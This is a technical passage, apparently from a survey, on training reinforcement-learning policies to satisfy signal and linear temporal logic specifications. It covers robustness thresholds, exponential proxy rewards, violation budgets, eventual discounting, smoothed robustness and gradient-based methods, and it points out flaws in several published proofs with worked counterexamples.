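Because robustness distinguishes a near miss from a hopeless run, one option is to constrain its average, $\mathbb{E}[\rho] \ge c$. However, this constraint can accept a policy that usually violates the specification. For example, a policy with robustness 1 on 40% of its runs and −0.1 on the other 60% averages 0.34, which meets a threshold of 0.3. The constraint can also reject a policy that almost always satisfies the specification. A policy with robustness 0.1 on 99% of its runs and −10 on the remaining 1% averages −0.001, which is below a threshold of 0.

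A threshold on expected robustness does imply something about satisfaction if robustness has a known maximum $\rho_{\max}$. Violating runs cannot raise the average above zero, and satisfying runs contribute at most $\rho_{\max}$ each, so

$$\Pr(\rho \ge 0) \ \ge\ \frac{\mathbb{E}[\rho]}{\rho_{\max}}.$$

In the patrol between two regions one unit wide, $\rho_{\max}$ is 0.5. Guaranteeing 95% satisfaction this way requires an expected robustness of at least 0.475, so the robot must pass close to the centre of each region. The constraint therefore rejects a policy that satisfies the patrol on every run with robustness 0.4, and the robot uses extra fuel to achieve a margin that the patrol doesn't require.

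Robustness also has the wrong form for a CMDP, because it is calculated from minima and maxima over the run rather than as a sum. Researchers have replaced the minima and maxima with smooth approximations, one of which leads to a widely used reward.

### The exponential reward and its missing logarithm

Aksaray and colleagues wanted a proxy reward that Q-learning could add up step by step. For a specification of the form "always $\phi$", their derivation has three steps:

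1. At each step $t$, check whether the recent window of states satisfies $\phi$. Let $I_t$ be 1 if it does and 0 if it does not. The run satisfies the specification exactly when the smallest $I_t$ is 1.
2. Replace the minimum with a smooth approximation, $\min_t I_t \approx -\frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_t e^{-\beta I_t}$. With $n$ windows, the error is at most $\frac{1}{\beta}\log n$, so a large $\beta$ makes it small.
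3. Drop the logarithm and the factor $\frac{1}{\beta}$. What remains is a sum, with a reward of $-e^{-\beta I_t}$ at each step.

For "eventually $\phi$", the same steps give a reward of $e^{\beta I_t}$. A second version of each reward uses the window's robustness in place of $I_t$.

Aksaray and colleagues justify the third step by arguing that the logarithm is strictly increasing, so removing it cannot change which policy is best. This holds when comparing two single runs but not always when comparing averages over runs, because one policy can have the higher average while the other has the higher average logarithm.

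Take a robot that must always stay out of a forbidden strip. It can take a shortcut that crosses the strip for one step on every run. Or it can follow a ledge, from which it slips on 20% of runs and then needs ten steps to climb out of the strip. With $\beta = 100$, a good step earns about $-4 \times 10^{-44}$, effectively zero, and a bad step earns −1. For runs of 900 steps, the two policies compare as follows:

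| Policy | Satisfaction probability | Expected sum of rewards | Expected value with the logarithm kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 0 | −1 | 0.00 |
| Ledge | 0.8 | −2 | 0.74 |

The shortcut scores higher than the ledge under the proxy reward, even though it never satisfies the specification. With the logarithm in place, the ledge scores much higher. Aksaray and colleagues state a theorem that the best policy under their reward falls short of the highest satisfaction probability by at most $\frac{1}{\beta}\log n$, which is about 0.07 here. If these are the only two policies, the shortfall is 0.8, so the theorem does not hold. Raising $\beta$ does not help, because a bad step lowers the total reward by 1 whatever $\beta$ is.

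The robustness version has the same gap in its proof and can fail more severely. Suppose one policy has a single window with robustness −0.5 on every run. Another has robustness 0.5 throughout 99% of its runs and a single window at −1 on the other 1%. With $\beta = 50$, the value Aksaray and colleagues used, the first policy's expected penalty is about $e^{25}$, or $7 \times 10^{10}$. The second policy's is about $0.01 \times e^{50}$, or $5 \times 10^{19}$. The first policy therefore has the higher expected reward, even though it always fails and the second succeeds on 99% of runs.

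These rewards still produced useful policies in the 2016 experiments. On a 16-cell grid, the agent had to visit two cells within every 2 steps. After 2,000 training episodes, Aksaray and colleagues ran each policy 500 times:

| Training reward | Satisfaction probability | Expected robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Based on satisfaction | 0.732 | 0.084 |
| Based on robustness | 0.936 | 0.422 |

The policy trained on robustness satisfied the specification more often than the one trained on satisfaction. Aksaray and colleagues attribute this to robustness giving a run that almost completes the patrol more reward than one that wanders, which lets the agent improve before its first success. On an easier task, reaching a single region within 7 steps, both kinds of policy succeeded on at least 99.9% of runs.

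However, the patrol test could not expose the weakness of expected robustness. Each region is a single cell, and the model places the agent at the centre of its cell, so every satisfying run has robustness exactly 0.5 and no policy could make up for failures by succeeding with a larger margin. The experiment supports using robustness as a training signal, but it does not show that a threshold on expected robustness would control the failure rate.

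### What a threshold of −40 allows

Ikemoto and Ushio also drop the logarithm, then constrain the expected discounted sum of the resulting reward, $J_{STL}$, to be at least $l_{STL}$. They describe $l_{STL}$ as a hyper-parameter that the designer tunes, and note that larger values make the agent more conservative. For the wheeled robot that had to visit two regions within every 99 steps, they set $l_{STL}$ to −40.

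With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\beta = 100$, each step at which the window fails subtracts $0.99^t$ from the score, and the other steps subtract almost nothing. A run that fails at all 1,001 steps scores about −100. A limit of −40 does not allow failure 40% of the time, because discounting gives earlier failures more weight than later ones.

The robot starts outside both regions, and copies of its first state fill the early windows. Every step therefore counts as a failure until the robot has visited both regions, although the specification gives it until step 99. At top speed, the trip from the middle of the starting area takes at least 33 steps. If the trip takes 35 steps, a policy that patrols perfectly afterward scores −29.7, even though it satisfies the specification on every run.

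Suppose the robot patrols only until step 126, then parks in one region for the rest of the run. Its windows start to fail at step 226, when the last visit to the other region drops out of the window. By then each failure subtracts only about a tenth of a point, and the amount keeps shrinking. The 775 failures from that step on subtract 10.3 points in all, bringing the total to just above −40. This policy meets the threshold and saves fuel for most of the run, but it never satisfies the specification.

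Ruling out such behaviour would require a very precise threshold. A failure at step 999 lowers the score by only 0.00004 points, so the threshold would have to be that close to the best attainable score, which the designer does not know in advance. In Ikemoto and Ushio's experiment, the share of successful runs did rise as the score improved. They measured this share separately, over 100 runs at each evaluation, and it is the evidence that their threshold worked on this task.

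Their second specification, which required the robot to enter either region by step 450 and stay for 49 more steps, shows a distortion in the other direction. Ikemoto and Ushio rescaled the "eventually" reward so that each step with a completed stay in the window earns 1, and set the threshold to 35. A robot that completes one such stay on every run and then leaves satisfies the specification with certainty, but scores less than 1. To reach 35, a robot that behaves the same way on every run must start its stay by step 53, much earlier than the formula's deadline, and remain there until the end, which the formula does not require.

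### A budget for violations

For an "always" formula, the exponential reward is in effect a charge of 1 for every bad step. A designer can also set such charges directly. *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives each rule an automaton that monitors the run and issues a cost when it detects a violation. The cost depends on the rule's weight, and a rule about reaching a goal keeps charging until the agent gets there. With $c_t$ as the total cost at step $t$, the constraint is

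$$(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big] \le d.$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ turns the sum into a weighted average cost per step that gives early steps the most weight. Suppose $\gamma = 0.99$, each violation has a cost of 1 and the budget $d$ is 0.02. The agent may then violate a rule at the first two steps of every run, or at every step from step 390 onwards.

The 2026 experiments used budgets of 0.02 and 0.1 in CARLA, a driving simulator, and further tests varied the budget. The collision rate is the share of steps with a collision:

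| Budget | Collision rate | Share of route completed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.229 | 0.033 |
| 0.02 | 0.143 | 0.077 |
| 0.05 | 0.273 | 0.020 |
| 0.1 | 0.170 | 0.236 |
| 0.5 | 0.395 | 0.045 |

The loosest budget produced the most collisions, but otherwise a tighter budget did not reliably reduce them. Of the two main budgets, the tighter one (0.02) had the higher average cost per episode, at 0.25 compared with 0.08 for the looser one (0.1). Each setting had only three random seeds, and the standard deviations of the collision rate ranged from 0.11 to 0.20, so chance may explain much of the inconsistency. The budget also limits a weighted total for colliding, leaving the track and crossing lane markings, so an agent can offset extra collisions by staying in its lane.

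A budget suits requirements where the amount of violation matters. If harm grows with each second spent in the forbidden strip, the shortcut is better than the ledge, because it has one bad step per run while the ledge averages two. Similarly, an operator may care how many minutes late the patrol is over a month, rather than whether it was ever late.

A budget can still guarantee a satisfaction probability if the sum is undiscounted and each bad step adds at least 1 to it. The expected number of bad steps is never smaller than the probability of at least one, so a budget of 0.05 bad steps per run guarantees that at least 95% of runs satisfy the rule. The guarantee is one-sided, and it can be very strict. A budget of 0.2 would rule out the ledge policy, which fails on 20% of runs but needs a budget of 2.

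Assigning a cost of 1 to the first violation in a run, and 0 to every other step, removes this mismatch. Steps after the automaton enters its "failed" state add nothing, so a run's total cost is 1 if it violates the rule and 0 otherwise, and the undiscounted expected cost equals the violation probability. This cost carries the same information as the terminal signal, but the agent receives it at the moment of failure. The method works for rules that a finite run can break, such as staying out of region C, but not for "visit A infinitely often", which no finite run can violate.

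### Runs without an end

An infinite run has no last step at which to award a terminal signal. An obvious proxy reward for the LTL patrol gives 1 point for each visit to the automaton's accepting state, "round complete", with the usual discounting.

Voloshin, Verma and Yue (2023), in *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay*, show how this goes wrong with a choice between two actions. Action A always leads to a loop that visits an accepting state every second step. Action B leads with probability $\alpha$ to a loop that visits one every step, and otherwise to a dead end. With ordinary discounting, A has value $1/(1-\gamma^2)$ and B has value $\alpha/(1-\gamma)$, or about 50 and 60 for $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\alpha = 0.6$. The agent chooses B and fails on 40% of runs, because the extra reward from more frequent visits outweighs the risk of reaching the dead end.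 Raising $\gamma$ does not remove the problem.

Their remedy, eventual discounting, applies the discount once per accepting visit and ignores the steps in between:

$$V_\pi = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^{N_t}\, \mathbf{1}\{b_t \text{ is accepting}\}\Big],$$

where $b_t$ is the automaton's state and $N_t$ is the number of accepting visits before step $t$. The first visit earns 1, the second $\gamma$, the third $\gamma^2$, however long the agent takes between them. Action A is now worth 100 and action B 60, which is the right order. Multiplying by $1-\gamma$ gives 1 and 0.6, exactly the satisfaction probabilities.

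The scaled value is not always exact. A run with $N$ accepting visits in total contributes $1-\gamma^N$. A satisfying run has infinitely many visits and contributes 1, but a run that makes some visits and then fails contributes more than 0. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a run that fails after 10 patrol rounds contributes 0.096, and one that fails after 100 rounds contributes 0.63. Voloshin and colleagues prove that

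$$\Pr(\pi \models \varphi) \ \le\ (1-\gamma)V_\pi \ \le\ \Pr(\pi \models \varphi) + O_\pi \log\frac{1}{\gamma},$$

where $O_\pi$ is the average number of accepting visits on runs that eventually fail. The scaled value never understates the satisfaction probability, but it can overstate it badly. Consider a robot with a 1 in 1,000 chance of slipping into region C on each round. It will slip eventually, so its satisfaction probability is 0, yet with $\gamma = 0.99$ its scaled value is 0.91. Raising $\gamma$ to 0.9999 brings the value down to 0.09.

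A constraint of $(1-\gamma)V_\pi \ge 0.9$ would therefore accept this robot at the lower setting. To know how large the error in $(1-\gamma)V_\pi$ could be, the designer needs an upper bound on $O_\pi$. Voloshin and colleagues show that the largest $O_\pi$ is finite when there are finitely many policies to consider. This covers finite environments, because some optimal policy there takes one fixed action in each augmented state, and there are only finitely many policies of that kind. With infinitely many policies, $O_\pi$ can be unbounded. For any number of rounds, there may then be a policy that completes that many before failing, so no fixed $\gamma$ makes the error small for every policy.

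Training adds an error in the opposite direction because training runs end. Suppose a patrol round takes 100 steps and each run lasts 1,000. A perfect policy makes ten accepting visits per run, so with $\gamma = 0.99$ its measured score is 0.096 instead of 1. Reaching 0.95 would take 299 rounds, or about 30,000 steps per run. A lower $\gamma$ shortens the runs needed but gives more credit to policies that eventually fail.

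Bozkurt and colleagues use an older, related scheme in their reward machines for STL. An accepting location earns a small reward $r$ and discounts the future by $1-r$, while other locations earn nothing and discount by $1-r^2$. Time between visits therefore still lowers the value, though only slightly per step. On an ordinary automaton, a perfect patrol with one accepting visit every 100 steps has a value of only 0.51 with $r = 0.01$ and 0.91 with $r = 0.001$. Its value approaches 1 only as $r$ approaches 0, whereas eventual discounting gives it a scaled value of 1 for any $\gamma$. At either value of $r$, a threshold of 0.95 would reject this patrol even though it always satisfies the specification.

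Shah and colleagues use eventual discounting as a constraint but set no numerical threshold. They replace the satisfaction probability with $V_\pi$ in the priority problem, so they don't need to translate a failure rate into a value of $V_\pi$. In practice the highest attainable $V_\pi$ is unknown, so they tune the weight on $V_\pi$ by hand.

An operator with a tolerable failure rate may do better to use a finite horizon. Voloshin and colleagues themselves suggest requiring the behaviour for a long but finite time as a reasonable relaxation. A patrol that must last a month, for example, has a final step, so the terminal signal applies and the threshold is a probability again.

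## Training a policy to maximise robustness

Some tasks, such as placing bread in a toaster with a robot arm, have no second objective, so a designer can train the policy to maximise expected robustness alone. As the previous section explained, a policy with higher expected robustness may still violate the specification more often. But robustness ranks failed runs, so training can make progress before the first success. The difficulty is that it gives one number for a whole run, while training has to adjust individual actions.

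### The score-function gradient

Let $\xi$ be a run of $T$ steps, and let each state $s_t$ include whatever memory the specification needs. A policy with parameters $\theta$ generates $\xi$ with probability

$$p_\theta(\xi) = p(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{T-1}\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\,P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t).$$

The expected robustness is $J(\theta)=\sum_\xi p_\theta(\xi)\,\rho(\xi)$, with an integral in place of the sum for continuous states. Training needs the gradient of $J$, meaning the direction in which a small change to $\theta$ raises it fastest, but the transition probabilities $P$ are unknown. A short derivation removes them:

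1. Only $p_\theta$ depends on $\theta$, so $\nabla J = \sum_\xi \rho(\xi)\,\nabla p_\theta(\xi)$.
2. Since $\nabla p_\theta = p_\theta\,\nabla\log p_\theta$, this sum is the expected value of $\rho(\xi)\,\nabla\log p_\theta(\xi)$ over the policy's own runs.
3. The logarithm turns the product into a sum. The terms for $p(s_0)$ and $P$ don't contain $\theta$, so their gradients are zero.

The result is

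$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\rho(\xi)\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big].$$

$\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$, known as the score, is the direction of parameter change that most increases the probability of the action the agent took. To estimate the gradient, the algorithm samples runs, multiplies each run's summed scores by its robustness, and averages the results. Actions from runs with high robustness become more likely. The formula doesn't contain the derivative of $\rho$, so it works even though $\rho$ contains minima and maxima, which aren't differentiable everywhere. Williams introduced this type of estimator in 1992 under the name REINFORCE.

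### Why one number per run gives noisy credit

The estimate is correct on average, but *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns that it can have high variance, because runs from similar starting states can end very differently. Robustness adds another difficulty, since a single moment often determines its value.

Suppose a robot makes 100 left-or-right choices per run. Each choice has its own parameter and is currently a fair coin toss. Only choice 40 affects robustness, which is 1 if the robot goes right there and −1 if it goes left. With the usual logistic parameters, the score is ½ for going right and −½ for going left. At choice 40, robustness times score is always ½, which correctly favours going right. At each of the other 99 choices, the product is ½ or −½ at random. One run therefore changes all 100 parameters by amounts equal in size,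 but only the change at choice 40 is useful. Averaging over more runs shrinks the random changes, but their combined size (the root of the sum of their squares) takes 99 runs to fall to the size of the useful change.

When the reward is a sum over steps, the algorithm can avoid part of this noise. An action cannot affect earlier rewards, and those rewards contribute nothing to the gradient on average, because the scores of the available actions, weighted by their probabilities, add up to zero. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes how REINFORCE leaves them out by multiplying each score only by the return from that step onwards. REINFORCE can also subtract a baseline, such as the return expected before the action, so that an action becomes more likely only when the return exceeds the baseline. In the example above, the average robustness is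 already 0, so subtracting it changes nothing.

Robustness cannot be split into past and future parts as a sum can, so Li, Vasile and Belta treat it as a single reward at the end of the run. The designer can do somewhat better for simple formulas. If the specification is "always $\mu(s)\ge 0$", the algorithm can subtract the lowest margin so far from the final robustness without bias, because the agent has already observed that margin when it picks its next action. Once the worst moment has passed, the difference is zero, so later actions receive neither credit nor blame. The algorithm still scores every action before that moment using the same final robustness.

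Li, Vasile and Belta trained their policies with relative entropy policy search, which gives run $i$, with robustness $\rho_i$, a weight proportional to $e^{\rho_i/\eta}$ and refits the policy to the weighted runs. The algorithm sets $\eta$ so that the new policy stays close to the old one. With $\eta=0.1$, for example, a run with robustness 0.3 gets about 7.4 times the weight of a run with robustness 0.1. Every step of a run gets the same weight.

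In the researchers' 2016 simulations, a three-joint arm had to avoid obstacles while reaching one goal or visiting three goals in order. On the single goal, a carefully tuned distance reward did about as well as robustness. On the ordered goals, robustness did considerably better, and the arm learned nothing useful from a reward with a few fixed values for success and failure. The researchers scored every policy by robustness, which favours the policy trained on it. They also trained policies on the rival rewards with a version of the algorithm that weights each step by its future reward. This helped only slightly, so using one weight per run probably did little harm at that level of simulated noise.

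In one experiment, a real Baxter robot learned to place bread in a toaster. The policy controlled seven joints and a gripper, and it learned from 80 updates of ten runs each, or about 80 minutes of motion. The toaster was absent during training, so when the arm moved through the toaster's position, it received a lower score instead of hitting it. The trained policy succeeded in all 10 trials. A policy trained on a hand-written reward never learned when to open the gripper, although an exhaustive search for better reward weights was not feasible on the physical robot.

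### Smoothing the minima and maxima

Other methods differentiate robustness itself. The exact minimum is awkward for them because it depends on one term at a time and has no gradient where two different terms tie. The usual substitute is log-sum-exp, the approximation behind Aksaray and colleagues' exponential reward:

$$\max_i x_i \approx \frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_{i=1}^n e^{\beta x_i}, \qquad \min_i x_i \approx -\frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_{i=1}^n e^{-\beta x_i}.$$

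The sum in the first formula is at least its largest term and at most $n$ times that term. The smoothed maximum therefore exceeds the true one by at most $\frac{1}{\beta}\log n$, and the smoothed minimum is below the true one by at most the same amount. With 100 terms and $\beta=10$, the error can reach 0.46. This is nearly the whole positive range in the patrol with regions one unit wide, where robustness cannot exceed 0.5. In a nested formula, the errors of the layers add up.

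Gilpin, Kurtz and Lin (2020), in *A Smooth Robustness Measure of Signal Temporal Logic for Symbolic Control*, point out that the worst case occurs when all the terms are equal, and that the overestimate can give a failed run a positive score. Suppose a robot waits 0.3 units outside a region for 100 steps. Every term of "eventually in the region" is −0.3, but with $\beta=10$ the smoothed value is 0.16. Gilpin and colleagues replace the smoothed maximum with a weighted average,

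$$\frac{\sum_i x_i e^{\beta x_i}}{\sum_i e^{\beta x_i}},$$

which can never exceed the largest term and here equals −0.3. With this change, and with "not" applied only to individual inequalities, a positive smoothed score guarantees that the run satisfies the formula.

A larger $\beta$ reduces the error but makes the gradient change more abruptly. *STLCG++* (2025) describes a common compromise in deep learning, which is to start with a rough approximation and sharpen it during training. *ScanSTL* (2026), a tool for computing robustness in parallel, provides the smoothed and exact versions separately, so the final evaluation can use the exact one.

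Long runs can also dilute the gradient from violating steps, even when the smoothed score has the right sign. Under log-sum-exp, each step's share of the minimum's gradient is proportional to $e^{-\beta x_i}$. Suppose 10 steps violate a rule by 0.1 and 90 others are exactly on the boundary. With $\beta=10$, the violating steps receive 23% of the gradient. With 990 steps on the boundary, their share drops to 2.7%, and most of the update goes to steps that need no correction.

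*SparseMax-∂STL* (Damera, Matheu and colleagues, 2026) approximates the minimum and maximum so that terms far enough from the extreme get exactly zero gradient. For a minimum, the method finds a cut-off $c$ such that the amounts by which terms fall below $c$ add up to a chosen number $\gamma$, and divides the gradient in proportion to those amounts. For margins of 0, 0.02 and 0.5 with $\gamma=0.1$, the cut-off is 0.06, so the first two margins get 60% and 40% of the gradient and the third gets none. The error is at most $\gamma/2$ for each minimum or maximum, however many terms it has.

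Damera and colleagues extended a simulated task, in which a robot arm works beside a person, from 10 to 80 seconds. The weight on the violating steps fell from 0.22 to 0.04 with a version of log-sum-exp corrected to avoid overestimates, but stayed at 1 with the new approximation. These tests optimise individual trajectories using a known model, so they do not measure how much a model-free learner would gain.

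### Smoothing moves the best solution slightly

Li, Ma and Belta state a lemma that, once $\beta$ is large enough, any point that maximises the exact robustness also maximises the smoothed version. They conclude that smoothing leaves the optimal policy unchanged. A one-variable example contradicts this. The function $\min(2x,\,1-x)$ peaks where its two lines cross, at $x=\tfrac13$. Its smoothed form is

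$$-\frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(e^{-2\beta x}+e^{-\beta(1-x)}\right).$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $2e^{-2\beta x}=e^{-\beta(1-x)}$, so the smoothed peak is at

$$x=\frac13+\frac{\ln 2}{3\beta}.$$

With $\beta=10$, the peak moves from 0.333 to 0.356. The shift shrinks as $\beta$ grows but is never zero. The proof sketch finds a sufficient $\beta$ for each alternative point separately, but points closer to the true peak need an ever larger $\beta$, so no single value works for all.

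A weaker guarantee does hold. If smoothing overestimates robustness by at most $e_+$ and underestimates it by at most $e_-$, the solution with the highest smoothed robustness has an exact robustness within $e_+ + e_-$ of the best possible. In the example, this bound is 0.069 and the actual loss is 0.023. The same bound applies to expected robustness, because the error limits hold for every run. Smoothing therefore loses little robustness when $\frac{1}{\beta}\log n$ is small compared with the margins that matter, but the designer has to check this for each formula and run length.

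### Temporal logic policy search

In 2017, Li, Ma and Belta introduced temporal logic policy search, which uses the smoothed formula to find a direction for improvement at each step. Because the designer knows the formula, an algorithm can calculate how moving any state in a run would change the smoothed robustness, even without information about which actions would produce that movement.

The policy chooses each action from a normal distribution,

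$$a_t \sim \mathcal{N}(K_t s_t + k_t,\; C_t),$$

where $K_t$ sets the response to the current state, $k_t$ is an offset and $C_t$ controls exploration. Every time step has its own values. The algorithm keeps $K_t$ fixed and learns the other two as follows:

1. Run the current policy $N$ times.
2. Shift each sampled run $\xi^i$ to a nearby run $\bar\xi^i$ with higher smoothed robustness, subject to $\lVert\bar\xi^i-\xi^i\rVert^2<\epsilon$.
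3. Fit a normal distribution to the shifted runs.
4. Calculate the probability density $p^i$ of each original run under that distribution, and give the run the weight $w^i = e^{\alpha p^i}/\sum_j e^{\alpha p^j}$, where $\alpha$ is a tuning parameter.
5. Refit the policy by weighted maximum likelihood. The new offset is $k_t'=\sum_i w^i k_t^i$, where $k_t^i$ is the offset from run $i$, and the new $C_t'$ is the weighted spread of those offsets.

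The second step ignores physics, so a shifted run might show a car sliding sideways. The robot never has to follow a shifted run, because these runs are used only to decide which real runs get more weight. Keeping $\epsilon$ small limits the mismatch, but Li, Ma and Belta report that training can diverge when $\beta$ is too small or the updates are too large.

The fourth step also loses much of the detail gained in the second. The shift contains a separate correction for every state, but each run gets a single weight that applies to all its steps. The weights can be numerically unstable too. In the experiments, a run consisted of 200 states with six numbers each, and a density over 1,200 numbers can be extremely large or small. If all the densities are tiny, the printed formula gives every run nearly equal weight, so someone reimplementing the method would do better to use the logarithm of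 the density.

Li, Ma and Belta tested the method on a simulated car with random noise in its motion. The first task was to reach a goal while avoiding an obstacle, and the second was to visit three goals in order without returning to any of them. With $\beta=9$ and 40 runs per update, the car learned to satisfy the first specification after about 30 updates (1,200 runs) and the second after about 50 (2,000 runs). They also trained relative entropy policy search on the exact robustness for comparison. The two methods performed similarly on the first task, but temporal logic policy search learned faster and reached a better policy on the second. Larger values of $\beta$ helped, with diminishing gains.

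The smoothed formula printed for the first task contains an error. It adds the goal and obstacle terms over all time steps inside one smoothed minimum, which expresses "always in the goal" instead of "eventually in the goal". Let $x_{t,1},\dots,x_{t,4}$ be the margins from the four sides of the goal at step $t$, and $y_t$ the margin from the obstacle. The correct expression is

$$-\frac{1}{\beta}\log\left[\left(\sum_t\frac{1}{\sum_j e^{-\beta x_{t,j}}}\right)^{-1}+\sum_t e^{-\beta y_t}\right].$$

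The printed formula puts most of its weight on the moments when the car is farthest from the goal, such as the start. The paper doesn't establish whether the experiments used it. The learning curves plot the exact robustness, so they are a valid measure of the trained policies either way.

### Turning the formula into timed subgoals

More recent work relies less on the final robustness score. *TGPO* (Meng, Chen and Fan, 2025) is still model-free but gives the agent feedback at every step. Since "eventually" leaves the time of arrival open, the algorithm chooses a time for each goal. For "reach A and reach B, each within 160 steps", it might choose step 35 for A and step 120 for B. The task then becomes a sequence of ordinary goal-reaching problems, with regions to avoid along the way.

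The policy's inputs are the chosen times, the current time and flags that record its progress. Its reward at each step has four parts with fixed weights: the margin for the current subgoal, a bonus for completing it, a bonus for completing all subgoals without a violation, and a penalty for breaking an avoidance rule. Robustness contributes to the reward only at the last step. The agent trains with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient algorithm that limits the size of each update.

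Some schedules are physically impossible, so the choice of times matters. During training, the algorithm mixes random schedules with schedules that have produced high robustness before. It also draws some using the critic, a learned estimate of future reward, with higher estimates making a schedule more likely to be drawn. At test time, it uses the schedule with the highest estimate.

Meng and colleagues tested ten STL formulas in each of five simulated environments, with seven random seeds. Their method succeeded on 87.5% of runs with a simple moving point, 86.5% with a drone and 61.6% with a four-legged robot. A policy with a window of past states succeeded on 84.1% of runs with the moving point, but most of the alternatives stayed below 10% on the drone and the four-legged robot. The test favoured the alternatives because they had ten attempts from each starting state and could keep the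 one with the highest robustness, while the new method had one attempt.

The researchers also varied the reward and memory on the moving point:

| Memory | Reward | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Time and flags | Final robustness only | 11.7% |
| Time and flags | Robustness and avoidance penalty | 46.9% |
| Time and flags | Robustness, avoidance penalty and subgoal bonus | 49.8% |
| Time and flags | Robustness, avoidance penalty and current margin | 84.6% |
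| Time only | Robustness, avoidance penalty and current margin | 47.5% |
| Neither | Robustness, avoidance penalty and current margin | 11.4% |
| Full method | All parts | 89.0% |

The current margin, one component of the formula's robustness, brought the largest single improvement when supplied immediately instead of at the end of the run. This is strong evidence that the timing of feedback limits learning, even for a simple system and a learner with suitable memory. However, the designer must again choose reward weights, and Meng and colleagues changed the avoidance penalty between environments.

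The method doesn't cover formulas with "or", nor those that place "eventually" inside "always". The patrol falls into the second group, because each moment of the mission has its own deadline and would need its own arrival time. The experiments used at most five adjustable times.

### Gradients through a simulator

If a simulator can calculate how each next state depends on the last state and action, an algorithm can trace the effect of a single action on robustness. Let $s_{t+1}=f(s_t,a_t)$ be the simulated motion and $\hat\rho$ the smoothed robustness. With the other actions held fixed, the chain rule gives

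$$\frac{d\hat\rho}{da_t}=\frac{d\hat\rho}{ds_{t+1}}\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_t}, \qquad \frac{d\hat\rho}{ds_t}=\frac{\partial\hat\rho}{\partial s_t}+\frac{d\hat\rho}{ds_{t+1}}\frac{\partial f}{\partial s_t}.$$

The calculation starts at the last state and works backwards. An action that has no effect on the critical moment gets a gradient near zero, whereas in the coin-toss example it got a random update. But the method needs continuous actions, and it needs $f$ and its derivatives, so it is not model-free.

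*Accelerated Learning with Linear Temporal Logic Using Differentiable Simulation* (Bozkurt, Belta and Lin, 2025) applies this idea to LTL, using rewards from an automaton in place of robustness. Its parking example shows why a differentiable simulator is not enough. A car travelling at 10 metres per second must stop in a parking area 10 to 20 metres ahead without entering the grass beyond it. Constant braking succeeds at any rate between 2.5 and 5 metres per second squared and fails at any other. The satisfaction probability is therefore flat almost everywhere, so its gradient does not show how to change the braking. The paper's method replaces each true-or-false fact with a probability that changes smoothly near the boundary, and tracks a probability for each automaton state.

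One study compared PPO and soft actor-critic (SAC), which do not use simulator gradients, with two algorithms that do. On a cart-pole task, the gradient-based algorithms earned a return above 0.8 within 20 million steps, where 1 means the requirement is certain to be satisfied. After 100 million steps, all five SAC runs and one PPO run had learned nothing useful. With the original true-or-false rewards, the gradient-based algorithms mostly did worse than PPO and SAC. Their advantage therefore depended on combining simulator gradients with smooth rewards.

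The accuracy of the gradients depends on the simulator. Meng and colleagues' comparison included a policy trained by differentiating robustness through the dynamics. It did well with a robot arm, much worse with a drone, and failed completely with a four-legged robot. They suggest that the simulator's approximate gradients did not match the abrupt forces of real foot contact.

Even accurate gradients can lead to a poor solution from which no small change helps. Zheng, Vasile and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robot Policies from Sparse Success Signals*, respond by training 64 policies together. They differentiate smoothed robustness through a physics simulator to get a gradient $\hat g_j$ for each policy $j$, then update policy $i$ by

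$$\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i+\frac{\epsilon}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left[K(\theta_j,\theta_i)\frac{\hat g_j}{\alpha}+\nabla_{\theta_j}K(\theta_j,\theta_i)\right].$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the step size and $N$ the number of policies. The kernel $K$ is close to 1 when two policies choose similar actions for the same observations and close to 0 when their actions differ. The first term moves each policy along its own gradient and those of similar policies. The second pushes similar policies apart, more strongly when $\alpha$ is larger. The update is a form of Stein variational gradient descent, a general method for spreading a set of points over the good regions of a search space.

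Zheng and colleagues tested a small drone and a robot arm. In the "unlock" task, the drone had to wait in one region for 0.6 seconds, enter a second within the next 2 seconds and then return home. In "random cue", a signal named a region that the robot first had to avoid and later had to occupy. "Pillar pull" required the drone to knock out any two of five pillars without disturbing the plate they supported. The table gives average success rates over six seeds; TD-MPC2 is a reinforcement learning method that learns its own model of the environment:

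| Task | 64 policies | One policy | PPO | SAC | TD-MPC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone, unlock | 87.67% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.02% |
| Drone, random cue | 71.93% | 68.63% | 13.98% | 19.53% | 74.33% |
| Drone, ping-pong | 11.30% | 4.03% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Drone, pillar pull | 5.35% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.78% |
| Arm, random cue | 99.98% | 93.22% | 83.33% | 25.00% | 96.72% |
| Arm, ping-pong | 35.78% | 7.78% | 0% | 6.70% | 0.32% |

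PPO, SAC and TD-MPC2 trained without simulator gradients and on dense rewards that the researchers generated and refined with Codex, an AI coding agent, so comparisons with them do not isolate the benefit of robustness. In a better test, the researchers kept the 64 policies and the simulator gradients but differentiated the dense reward instead of robustness. Success fell from 87.67% to 45.17% on "unlock" and from 11.30% to zero on drone ping-pong, but by only about six percentage points on "random cue". Robustness therefore seems to help most when events must happen in order or depend on a precise contact.

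The benefit of the population is harder to judge because the full population used 64 times as much simulation as a single policy. Each policy had the same number of runs whether it trained alone or with 63 others. The researchers could also select the best of the 64 afterwards. A fairer comparison would train 64 policies independently with the same total amount of simulation and select the best.

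On a real drone, the policy trained in simulation completed the cue task in 37 of 60 attempts. Ping-pong was much harder. The drone touched the ball in a third of its 60 attempts, but it sent the ball into the target and stayed in the air only once.

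## Solving the constrained problem with a learned multiplier

For tasks such as the fuel-saving patrol, the threshold problem is to find the policy with the highest return among those whose satisfaction probability is at least $p$. Standard reinforcement learning maximises a single sum and cannot enforce a threshold. The usual remedy is to combine the return and the satisfaction probability in one weighted sum and learn the weight during training.

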